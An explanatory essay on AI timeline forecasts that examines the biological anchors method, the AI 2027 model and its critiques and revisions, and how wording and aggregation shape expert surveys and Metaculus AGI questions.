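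Yudkowsky's record is mixed so far. He expected AI well before 2050, and most forecasters have since moved toward earlier dates. He also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete, but Astral Codex Ten argues that this hasn't happened, because progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky had allowed for this possibility, reasoning that AI would come early either because existing methods worked quickly or because researchers tired of waiting would find better ones.

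The claim that the anchors contain no information is a little too strong. At 10.7-fold growth a year, crossing the thirteen orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest medians takes less than 13 years, so even a very vague target can produce a fairly narrow range of dates. But the range is narrow because of the growth rate, not because of anything about brains, and it is useful only if the true requirement lies between the anchors. Yudkowsky disputes that it does, and the growth data can't settle the question.

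In an external review published in 2022, Jennifer Lin objected that prior beliefs dominate the result. The example above supports her objection, because someone sure of short horizons gets 2037, someone sure of long ones gets 2054, and in 2020 neither could have shown the other to be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped build the AI 2027 forecast, presented the same flexibility as a strength in a comment on the *Draft report on AI timelines*. He compared the framework to a climate model and said that it assumed almost nothing. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a larger requirement and a different trend. This makes the model useful for locating a disagreement, but it also means that the resulting date reflects whatever the user already believed about the requirement.

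### Can a bound fail?

Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, defended the method. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he said that most of the critique addressed assumptions the report explicitly does not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he acknowledged most of the weaknesses people had raised but still found the method useful because he wanted only limits on the date.

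The idea is reasonable because training one enormous model is a brute-force route, so if it becomes affordable by a certain year, a cleverer route should succeed sooner. Even the evolution anchor gives about a 50% chance of affordable training this century. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether that anchor is a true ceiling, since repeating evolution would also mean simulating the environment in which the animals lived, which would take more compute. Cotra was less clear than Karnofsky about what kind of limit the single training run was. Astral Codex Ten reports that she saw reasons to treat it as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by making it her central estimate.

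The 2020 forecast now looks too late, but if it is read as an upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive, an early arrival can't refute it. Karnofsky argued for this reading in 2021, so he didn't invent it to rescue a failed prediction. It would take a very long time to show that the forecast was too early. The model gave a 22% chance that training would still be unaffordable in 2100, so even a century without transformative AI would be weak evidence against it.

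The lower bound is more vulnerable to contrary evidence. Cotra's model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. If it does arrive by then, a rival forecaster who had said 50% will have given that outcome about six times the probability that the model did.

A sharper test would use compute instead of dates. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, the largest training run passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025, and no transformation followed. That counts against the anchor, though Cotra had given it only 5% of the weight. If companies could sustain the same growth, training runs would reach the medians of the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors in about 2029, 2031 and 2034, and the evolution anchor's median in about 2038. Each anchor covers a wide range of compute, so only passing the top of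 that range without transformative AI would refute it.

For such a test to work, the forecasters would have to agree beforehand on how to measure algorithmic efficiency, the input with the largest known error. They would also have to keep the definition of transformative AI fixed, but Cotra lowered her threshold for it within two years.

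## The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The project based its threshold on METR's time horizon, whereas Cotra had based hers on the brain five years earlier.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the technical supplement that explains the dates, presents two models of when the leading company would develop a "superhuman coder". To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer it has, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system doesn't have to be able to decide which experiments are worth running. Outsiders might struggle to tell when the forecast had come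 true, because the system would be developed and used inside a company.

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, after they allowed for factors outside the models. They still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, which is possible because the distributions have long tails of late dates.

### Extending the time horizon

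The first model starts from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. The forecaster estimates how long the horizon must become and how fast it will double. The brackets below give 80% ranges, and a year means 2,000 hours of work.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgement |
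| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same | METR's trends, weighted by judgement |
| Chance that doublings keep getting shorter | 45% | 40% | Judgement |
| Chance that they keep getting longer | 10% | 10% | Judgement |
| Time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Companies' internal lead over public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same | Judgement |
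| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) | Judgement |

Lifland's figure was as high as 1,200 years because METR's tasks come with clear feedback and the people it timed were slower than a company's best engineers. He thought a system might therefore need a very long horizon on METR's scale before it could handle real six-month projects.

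A computer then runs the model thousands of times. In each run it draws a random value for every uncertain input, mostly from lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Each run gives one date, and if 30% of the dates fall before 2028, the model's probability for that outcome is 30%. This procedure, called Monte Carlo sampling, shows what the ranges imply together but can't make them more accurate.

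With Jurkovic's central values, AI's time horizon has to double 10 times to go from 15 minutes to about 250 hours. This takes 45 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, or 29 months if each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before. Making the AI fast and cheap enough adds four months, for totals of 49 and 33 months.

The model then shortens the time until a superhuman coder to account for AI's help with the research. In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from compute. Progress from compute continues at its old pace, while algorithmic progress accelerates from 1.1 to 5.5 times its 2024 rate. This cuts the remaining time by about 40%. Subtracting the internal lead gives an arrival date of July 2027 if doubling times stay constant and October 2026 if they shrink.

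### Benchmarks plus gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second model. It starts from the date when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. That score is roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours per problem. The model then adds the time AI needs to cross a series of gaps between the benchmark and real work. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated the gaps. The table gives the median estimates in months at the 2024 pace of progress.

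| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The median total is higher than these sums because each gap could be far larger than its median but not far smaller. For the gap that involves working without tests or detailed instructions, Lifland's range was 0.8 to 45 months. He got it by guessing three ranges and having OpenAI's o3-mini combine them, and he kept the result because it seemed about right.

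The second model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three used the same structure, so FutureSearch's median is four or five years later than the others entirely because it judged the inputs differently.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The most consequential assumption is the 10% reduction in each doubling time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for all future doublings is

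4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. In general, if T is the first doubling time and *a* is the reduction, the horizon after *t* months is

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − a·t/T)^(ln 2/ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when *a* is 0.1, so H grows without limit as *t* approaches T/*a*. The starting horizon H₀ doesn't affect that date. The next table gives the time to reach Jurkovic's threshold of about 250 hours, before any adjustment for AI's help with research.

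| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 1 second | 89 months | 39 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, a system whose starting horizon is 60 billion times shorter reaches the threshold only 15 months later. The choice of threshold also matters much less. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months if the doubling time is constant but less than eight if it shrinks.

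The date depends heavily on the size of the reduction. At 5% per doubling, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15% after 30. The curve can still be useful as an approximation, since the model stops using it at the threshold. But the threshold may be so far along the curve that the approach to infinity largely determines the date.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal, examined the supplement and its code. titotal first objected that many curves grow faster than an exponential, and the supplement gave little reason for choosing this one. The supplement's empirical argument was that METR had measured faster growth since 2024. titotal replied that this could equally be a lasting shift to a faster exponential or a temporary increase.

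The conceptual argument was that extra length matters less as tasks get longer, so going from one month to two is easier than going from one day to two. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, because AI learns from examples and short tasks have far more published examples than long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that progress was accelerating because companies now release models sooner after training them. But if older models were released after a longer delay, progress between models was slower than the release dates suggest, which counts against acceleration. They withdrew the argument.

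titotal then fitted the shrinking-doubling curve and a different faster-than-exponential curve to METR's data. Both fitted closely, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of only a few months. Lifland conceded that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible.

As titotal pointed out, the model also included no uncertainty in the 10% figure, even though the date depends heavily on it. Lifland had already corrected this in a May revision that reached the website in June. The correction moved each model's median by only about a month, so the omission had hardly biased the central forecast.

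Lifland replied to the nanosecond example that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance that doubling times shorten, because the argument for shortening is stronger for long tasks. That is reasonable, but the April code used the same chance for every horizon. The May version makes the chance rise with the horizon, which added five months to the first model's median. titotal found this version odd too, because it gives about a 90% chance of eventual faster-than-exponential growth, even before AI speeds up research, and no data yet show a delayed start to such growth.

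titotal's test against the past was the most productive. Neither of the median curves matched METR's earlier data well, and the one with shrinking doublings was worse. Running the model backwards to 2022 also implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

An error in the code explains this result. Suppose AI currently multiplies algorithmic progress by 1.1 and a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5. The intended formula makes the amount above 1 grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5, so the multiplier is 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. For earlier and earlier dates, the intended multiplier approaches 1, meaning no help from AI, but the faulty one falls toward zero. Lifland and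 Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and said it had moved their median by about nine months.

titotal found other problems in the second model. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores that reached 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation did not use it. It drew dates from ranges the forecasters had chosen, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The fit also assumed a maximum score of around 2. When titotal let the data set the maximum, the curve was already levelling off. Lifland defended the assumed maximum because existing solutions already scored 1.0, well above the ceiling in titotal's fit. He was right about that, but it means that judgement set both the ceiling and the dates.

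Even the graph the authors shared publicly did not come from the model. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier, but the code used 10%. Lifland checked the graph against simulated runs, agreed that it was unrepresentative and apologised. The authors paid titotal $500 for the corrections but kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

The May revision moved Lifland's medians from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first median and 8 to the second.

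### A flawed model or intuition?

Lifland defended the model as the "least bad" available. Publishing it showed where his dates came from and let others improve on it. He also thought that a forecaster who used only well-measured quantities would leave out some of the most important ones, such as how much AI speeds up AI research.

titotal answered that a complicated model has to justify its complications. With 11 data points and nine or more adjustable inputs, a forecaster can get almost any date and may tune the inputs toward an answer without meaning to. titotal also objected to how people used the result, because some were making life decisions on the strength of what looked like rigorous research. The better course, on this view, is to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. That advice is harder to follow than it sounds, since carrying on as usual is also a bet about when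 AI will arrive.

Lifland has the better argument on whether to publish the model. Having the code meant that a stranger could run it backwards and get an implausible result, a check that isn't possible with a hunch. But titotal is right that the presentation made the forecast look more empirical than it was. A disclaimer was added in December 2025 saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which implicitly accepted this criticism.

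### Grading the scenario's first year

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

That number depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, so that compute would not dominate, and got 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their method is sensible because the main uncertainty is what a given amount of compute can achieve. If AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 in the scenario, progress at a constant 58% of the scenario's pace would delay this to spring 2028, and progress at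 84% would delay it to spring 2027.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | Reached by October |
| 80% time horizon on the model's central path to March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon on the public graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

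The last two rows compare the same measurements with different predictions. The measurements count as a success for a path from the April model but as a failure for the graph that people saw. Both comparisons are informative, but only the graph was public before the outcome.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Some were very easy, such as a passage describing how companies train models to follow a written specification. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that this was already true when they wrote it.

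The grades mainly test the scenario's near-term trends. They can't test whether doubling times shrink, because a year is too short for the two curves to separate. These are the 80% horizons from the model's central inputs, again leaving out AI's help with research.

| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.0 hours | 1.1 hours |
| December 2026 | 6.3 hours | 16 hours |
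| December 2027 | 40 hours | 1,500 hours |

METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect the difference in the first row. The central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, which also includes AI's help, requires an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, a much harder test.

The grades also don't measure the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Naam judges AI 2027's projected horizons to be far too high, based on OpenAI's internal results. A forecast can therefore be on pace for METR's tasks but wrong about when a company could do without its engineers.

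### New data and new thresholds

The forecasters moved their dates both earlier and later, and they also changed the event they were forecasting. An automated coder is a system that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher is one that it would rather keep than its entire research staff.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
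|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both April models in December. It forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than they had, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, had already taken Kokotajlo's later dates as proof that the scenario was fiction rather than science. But a revised forecast is not an outcome against which the scenario can be tested, and within a year the dates had moved earlier again.

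The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, partly because of METR's enlarged task suite and new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement showed that one year was enough. The change removes 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at a constant four months each, and less if doublings get shorter. So perhaps a third of the shift in his forecast came from lowering the required horizon, and most of the rest from faster measured progress.

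In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that this threshold was a "huge" weakness, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They added two alternatives, one using company revenue and one using uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coders. The simple uplift version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, with a doubling time of five months:

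5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives spring 2028, but the present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups as low as 1.04, which METR thought was biased downward, and Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The date becomes spring 2030 with a speed-up of 1.04 and autumn 2027 with a speed-up of 4.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The same people chose the inputs for all three, however, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project says they tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but that Lifland had already seen the simple version's output when he set his uplift inputs. The project also regraded the scenario and found that progress was running at 70–90% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo used 75%, which puts the automated coder in mid-2027.

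### The November 2026 revision

In a report on Anthropic's research published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

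They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, this uplift had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR's central estimate is right, the model failed a fairly severe test by forecasting too slow an increase in uplift.

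But the measurement is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only a factor of about 1.2, which would be much less surprising. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Outsiders therefore can't check the result that changed the forecast most.

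Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date. In one, they kept only the simulated runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the median later, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is the right way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is sound, but that structure becomes doubtful when nearly all the runs fail to match the data. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had been wrong.

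In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Since August, the project's forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, but the project urged companies in its November post to pause or slow down. If they do, and no superhuman AI researcher appears by the end of 2027, the forecast will not have been tested.

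## How wording changes the answers of surveys and AGI questions

The AI Futures Project changed its milestones as well as its dates, so it is hard to tell how much the new wording contributed to each shift. A survey can isolate the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times since 2016 with researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It also asks them about human extinction, but the wording experiments on dates are more instructive.

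### Every task and every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals to take a survey, and 2,778 of them answered. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports this as a 15% response rate among working addresses. Each person received only some of the questions.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 1,714 people's forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question, with 774 answers, was about full automation of labour, defined as when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of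 full automation of labour by 2116.

In every round of the survey, respondents have put full automation of labour decades later than HLMI, although the two dates should nearly agree. A surgeon's job, for example, consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and supervising a team. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of a surgeon's tasks, including coordinating them. Full automation of labour should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI.

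| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the last round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The date comes from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

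Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That can't explain much of it. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, but full automation of labour only a 10% chance within 50. If the possibility of disruption accounted for the whole difference, respondents would have to think a disruption severe enough to stop progress was at least 80% likely. (This treats the medians of two groups as one person's beliefs, so it is only a rough check.)

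The order of the questions may matter more. AI Impacts first asked the labour group about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just dated the hardest case they can think of is unlikely to give an earlier date for all occupations together. The survey did not prompt the HLMI group to look for the hardest task. If question order explains the difference, the labour group's later date may be the more considered of the two.

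Readers usually hear only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, found that the media and other writers had reported it far more widely than the date for full automation of labour. Specialists sometimes miss the distinction too. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question explicitly excluded deployment.

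### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any processing.

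| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50% gave a date 20 years away, while those asked how likely it was within 20 years gave it only a 30% chance. After AI Impacts fitted curves to the answers, the 50% date was 17 years away (2040) for the first group and 34 years away (2057) for the second. The same effect had appeared in 2016 and 2022.

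Respondents were randomly assigned to a form, so differences between the two groups of people are very unlikely to explain the gap in their answers. Someone with settled beliefs would give the same probability curve on either form. Many respondents probably work out a view as they answer, using the numbers in the question as a guide. A researcher who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may take that as the range of reasonable dates, while one who has to name a year for a 90% chance must assume that the event will almost certainly happen.

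Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they started working in it. Extending those answers at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years. Depending on the question, the same survey therefore gives anything from 17 years to 93 years (2023 to 2116).

### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent gives three points, but AI Impacts needs a probability for every year. It therefore fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers, giving a curve that rises from zero toward 100%. The curve has two adjustable constants, so it can match two points exactly but not always the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

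The method of combining the curves matters more. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probability for each year and report the year in which the average reaches 50%, so 2047 is not the middle respondent's answer. If three people give an event chances of 2%, 30% and 97% by some year, the mean is 43% and the median is 30%, and either could be called the group's forecast. Averaging the years instead would be useless, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer across all respondents for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years.

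| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The table comes from Adamczewski, whose recalculation gives 2110 for the labour question instead of the published 2116. He prefers the last row but has very low confidence that medians are an improvement. Merging the questions stops people from picking whichever date they like, but it hides a contradiction in the answers, and the resulting date depends on how much weight each question gets.

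Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. No method of averaging can represent a group split this way, because the combined date falls between the two clusters and matches the views of few people in either.

### Who answers

Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias by age or country less of a concern, but people with strong views on AI's future could still have been more likely to respond within every group. By December 2024 the response rate had dropped to 10%. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

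Earlier surveys had worse samples. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents to a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom were leading AI experts. Seventy-two had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and people who go to such a conference are likely to take the subject seriously. Definitions of HLMI also vary. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the term for machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, a much lower bar than every task.

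### Metaculus replaces the definition with tests

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, tries to avoid these problems with detailed resolution criteria. Its two main questions about AGI each require a single system to pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
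| Knowledge and language | 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | 90% on average, and at least 75% in each subject, on the exam collection MMLU |
| Problem-solving | A 75th-percentile score on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from written instructions |
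| Median date | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The medians are from Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026, when each question had at least 1,800 forecasters. In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

A system has to pass every test, so the date depends on the one it passes last. For the harder question, that may well be the model car test, which has little to do with whether AI can replace office workers. A forecaster who expects AI to transform research in 2028 could therefore reasonably give a much later date for this question.

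The criteria also leave room for argument. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019 and never awarded its silver prize, so no organiser can settle whether this was a Turing test "of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The SAT condition allows fewer than ten such exams in the training data, which outsiders can't verify for a model trained on much of the web.

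Even a multiple-choice exam can be a poor criterion for AGI. Aryo Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A system that knows virology could score below 75% because of errors in the answer key. Precise criteria make a forecast easier to score, but the outcome may then depend on things other than AGI, such as whether anyone runs the tests.

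### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, uses people's judgment instead of tests to decide whether AGI has arrived. It regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and counts it as having arrived when most panelists agree that it exists.

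The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

It is easy to quote the date without the assumption, but omitting the assumption changes the meaning. A person who held both median beliefs would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. Their overall forecast would reach 50% only when the conditional forecast reached 62.5%, which happens later than 2050.

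Asking experts to predict the panel's future opinion has caused one reporting error. The institute first published a 23% probability that AI progress by 2030 would match its "rapid" scenario. It corrected the text after criticism from titotal and others, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario. The two figures can differ completely. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all answer 23%, even though none of them thought there was any chance that a majority would choose it.

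### Dates that don't share an event

The forecasts so far give 2028, 2032, 2042, 2050 and 2098. Their mean is 2050, which matches the panel's date only by coincidence. Averaging can reduce error when several people estimate the same quantity, but these dates are for five different events, and one of them is conditional. Some are medians of individual forecasts, while AI Impacts' dates come from an average of probabilities.

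Converting all the forecasts to one definition would not remove the disagreement either. HLMI includes physical tasks and the panel's AGI doesn't, so HLMI looks like the harder target in that respect. But AI Impacts' respondents expected HLMI eight years sooner than the panel expected AGI, and they answered more than a year before the panel. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training and the same data often disagree about timelines even when they agree on definitions.

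Depending on how a survey defines AGI, some researchers may answer that it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% answered that AGI already exists, and 52% that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but no future date can summarise the views of a group in which about a fifth think AGI already exists.

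### How earlier predictions turned out

In AI Impacts' first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers also predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. The accuracy of these forecasts varied, and some were wrong by decades. Respondents expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and language models could do this by 2023. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, around 2050. In November 2025 the company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. Respondents also expected AI to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, which was too early.

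Respondents did not anticipate this pattern well when they later revised their forecasts. AI Impacts repeated 18 tasks from 2016, and forecasts for 15 of them had moved later by 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 round, respondents gave AI an even chance of building a payment website from scratch by 2028. That date was probably too late, given what OpenAI's coding agents could do in 2026.

Scoring the milestones is not straightforward, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories "could implement it in less than a year". A demonstration before the forecast date can show that the forecast was too late. It is harder to show that a forecast was too early, because if nobody has built a laundry robot by the forecast date, for example, perhaps no well-funded laboratory tried.

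People who distrust experts' predictions of when human-level AI will arrive often cite a 2012 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. The two analysed 95 dated predictions and concluded that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* repeated the point about experts in its coverage of the 2023 survey.

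That part of the finding rested on a mistake. Grace reported in 2016 that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column, thinking it identified experts when it recorded how each predictor had reached a date. They agreed with her. Later comparisons have found differences between experts and non-experts, but not in a consistent direction. The experts in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* typically gave dates decades later than the non-experts, who were readers of an article about a poker-playing AI. Portfolio notes that on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts.

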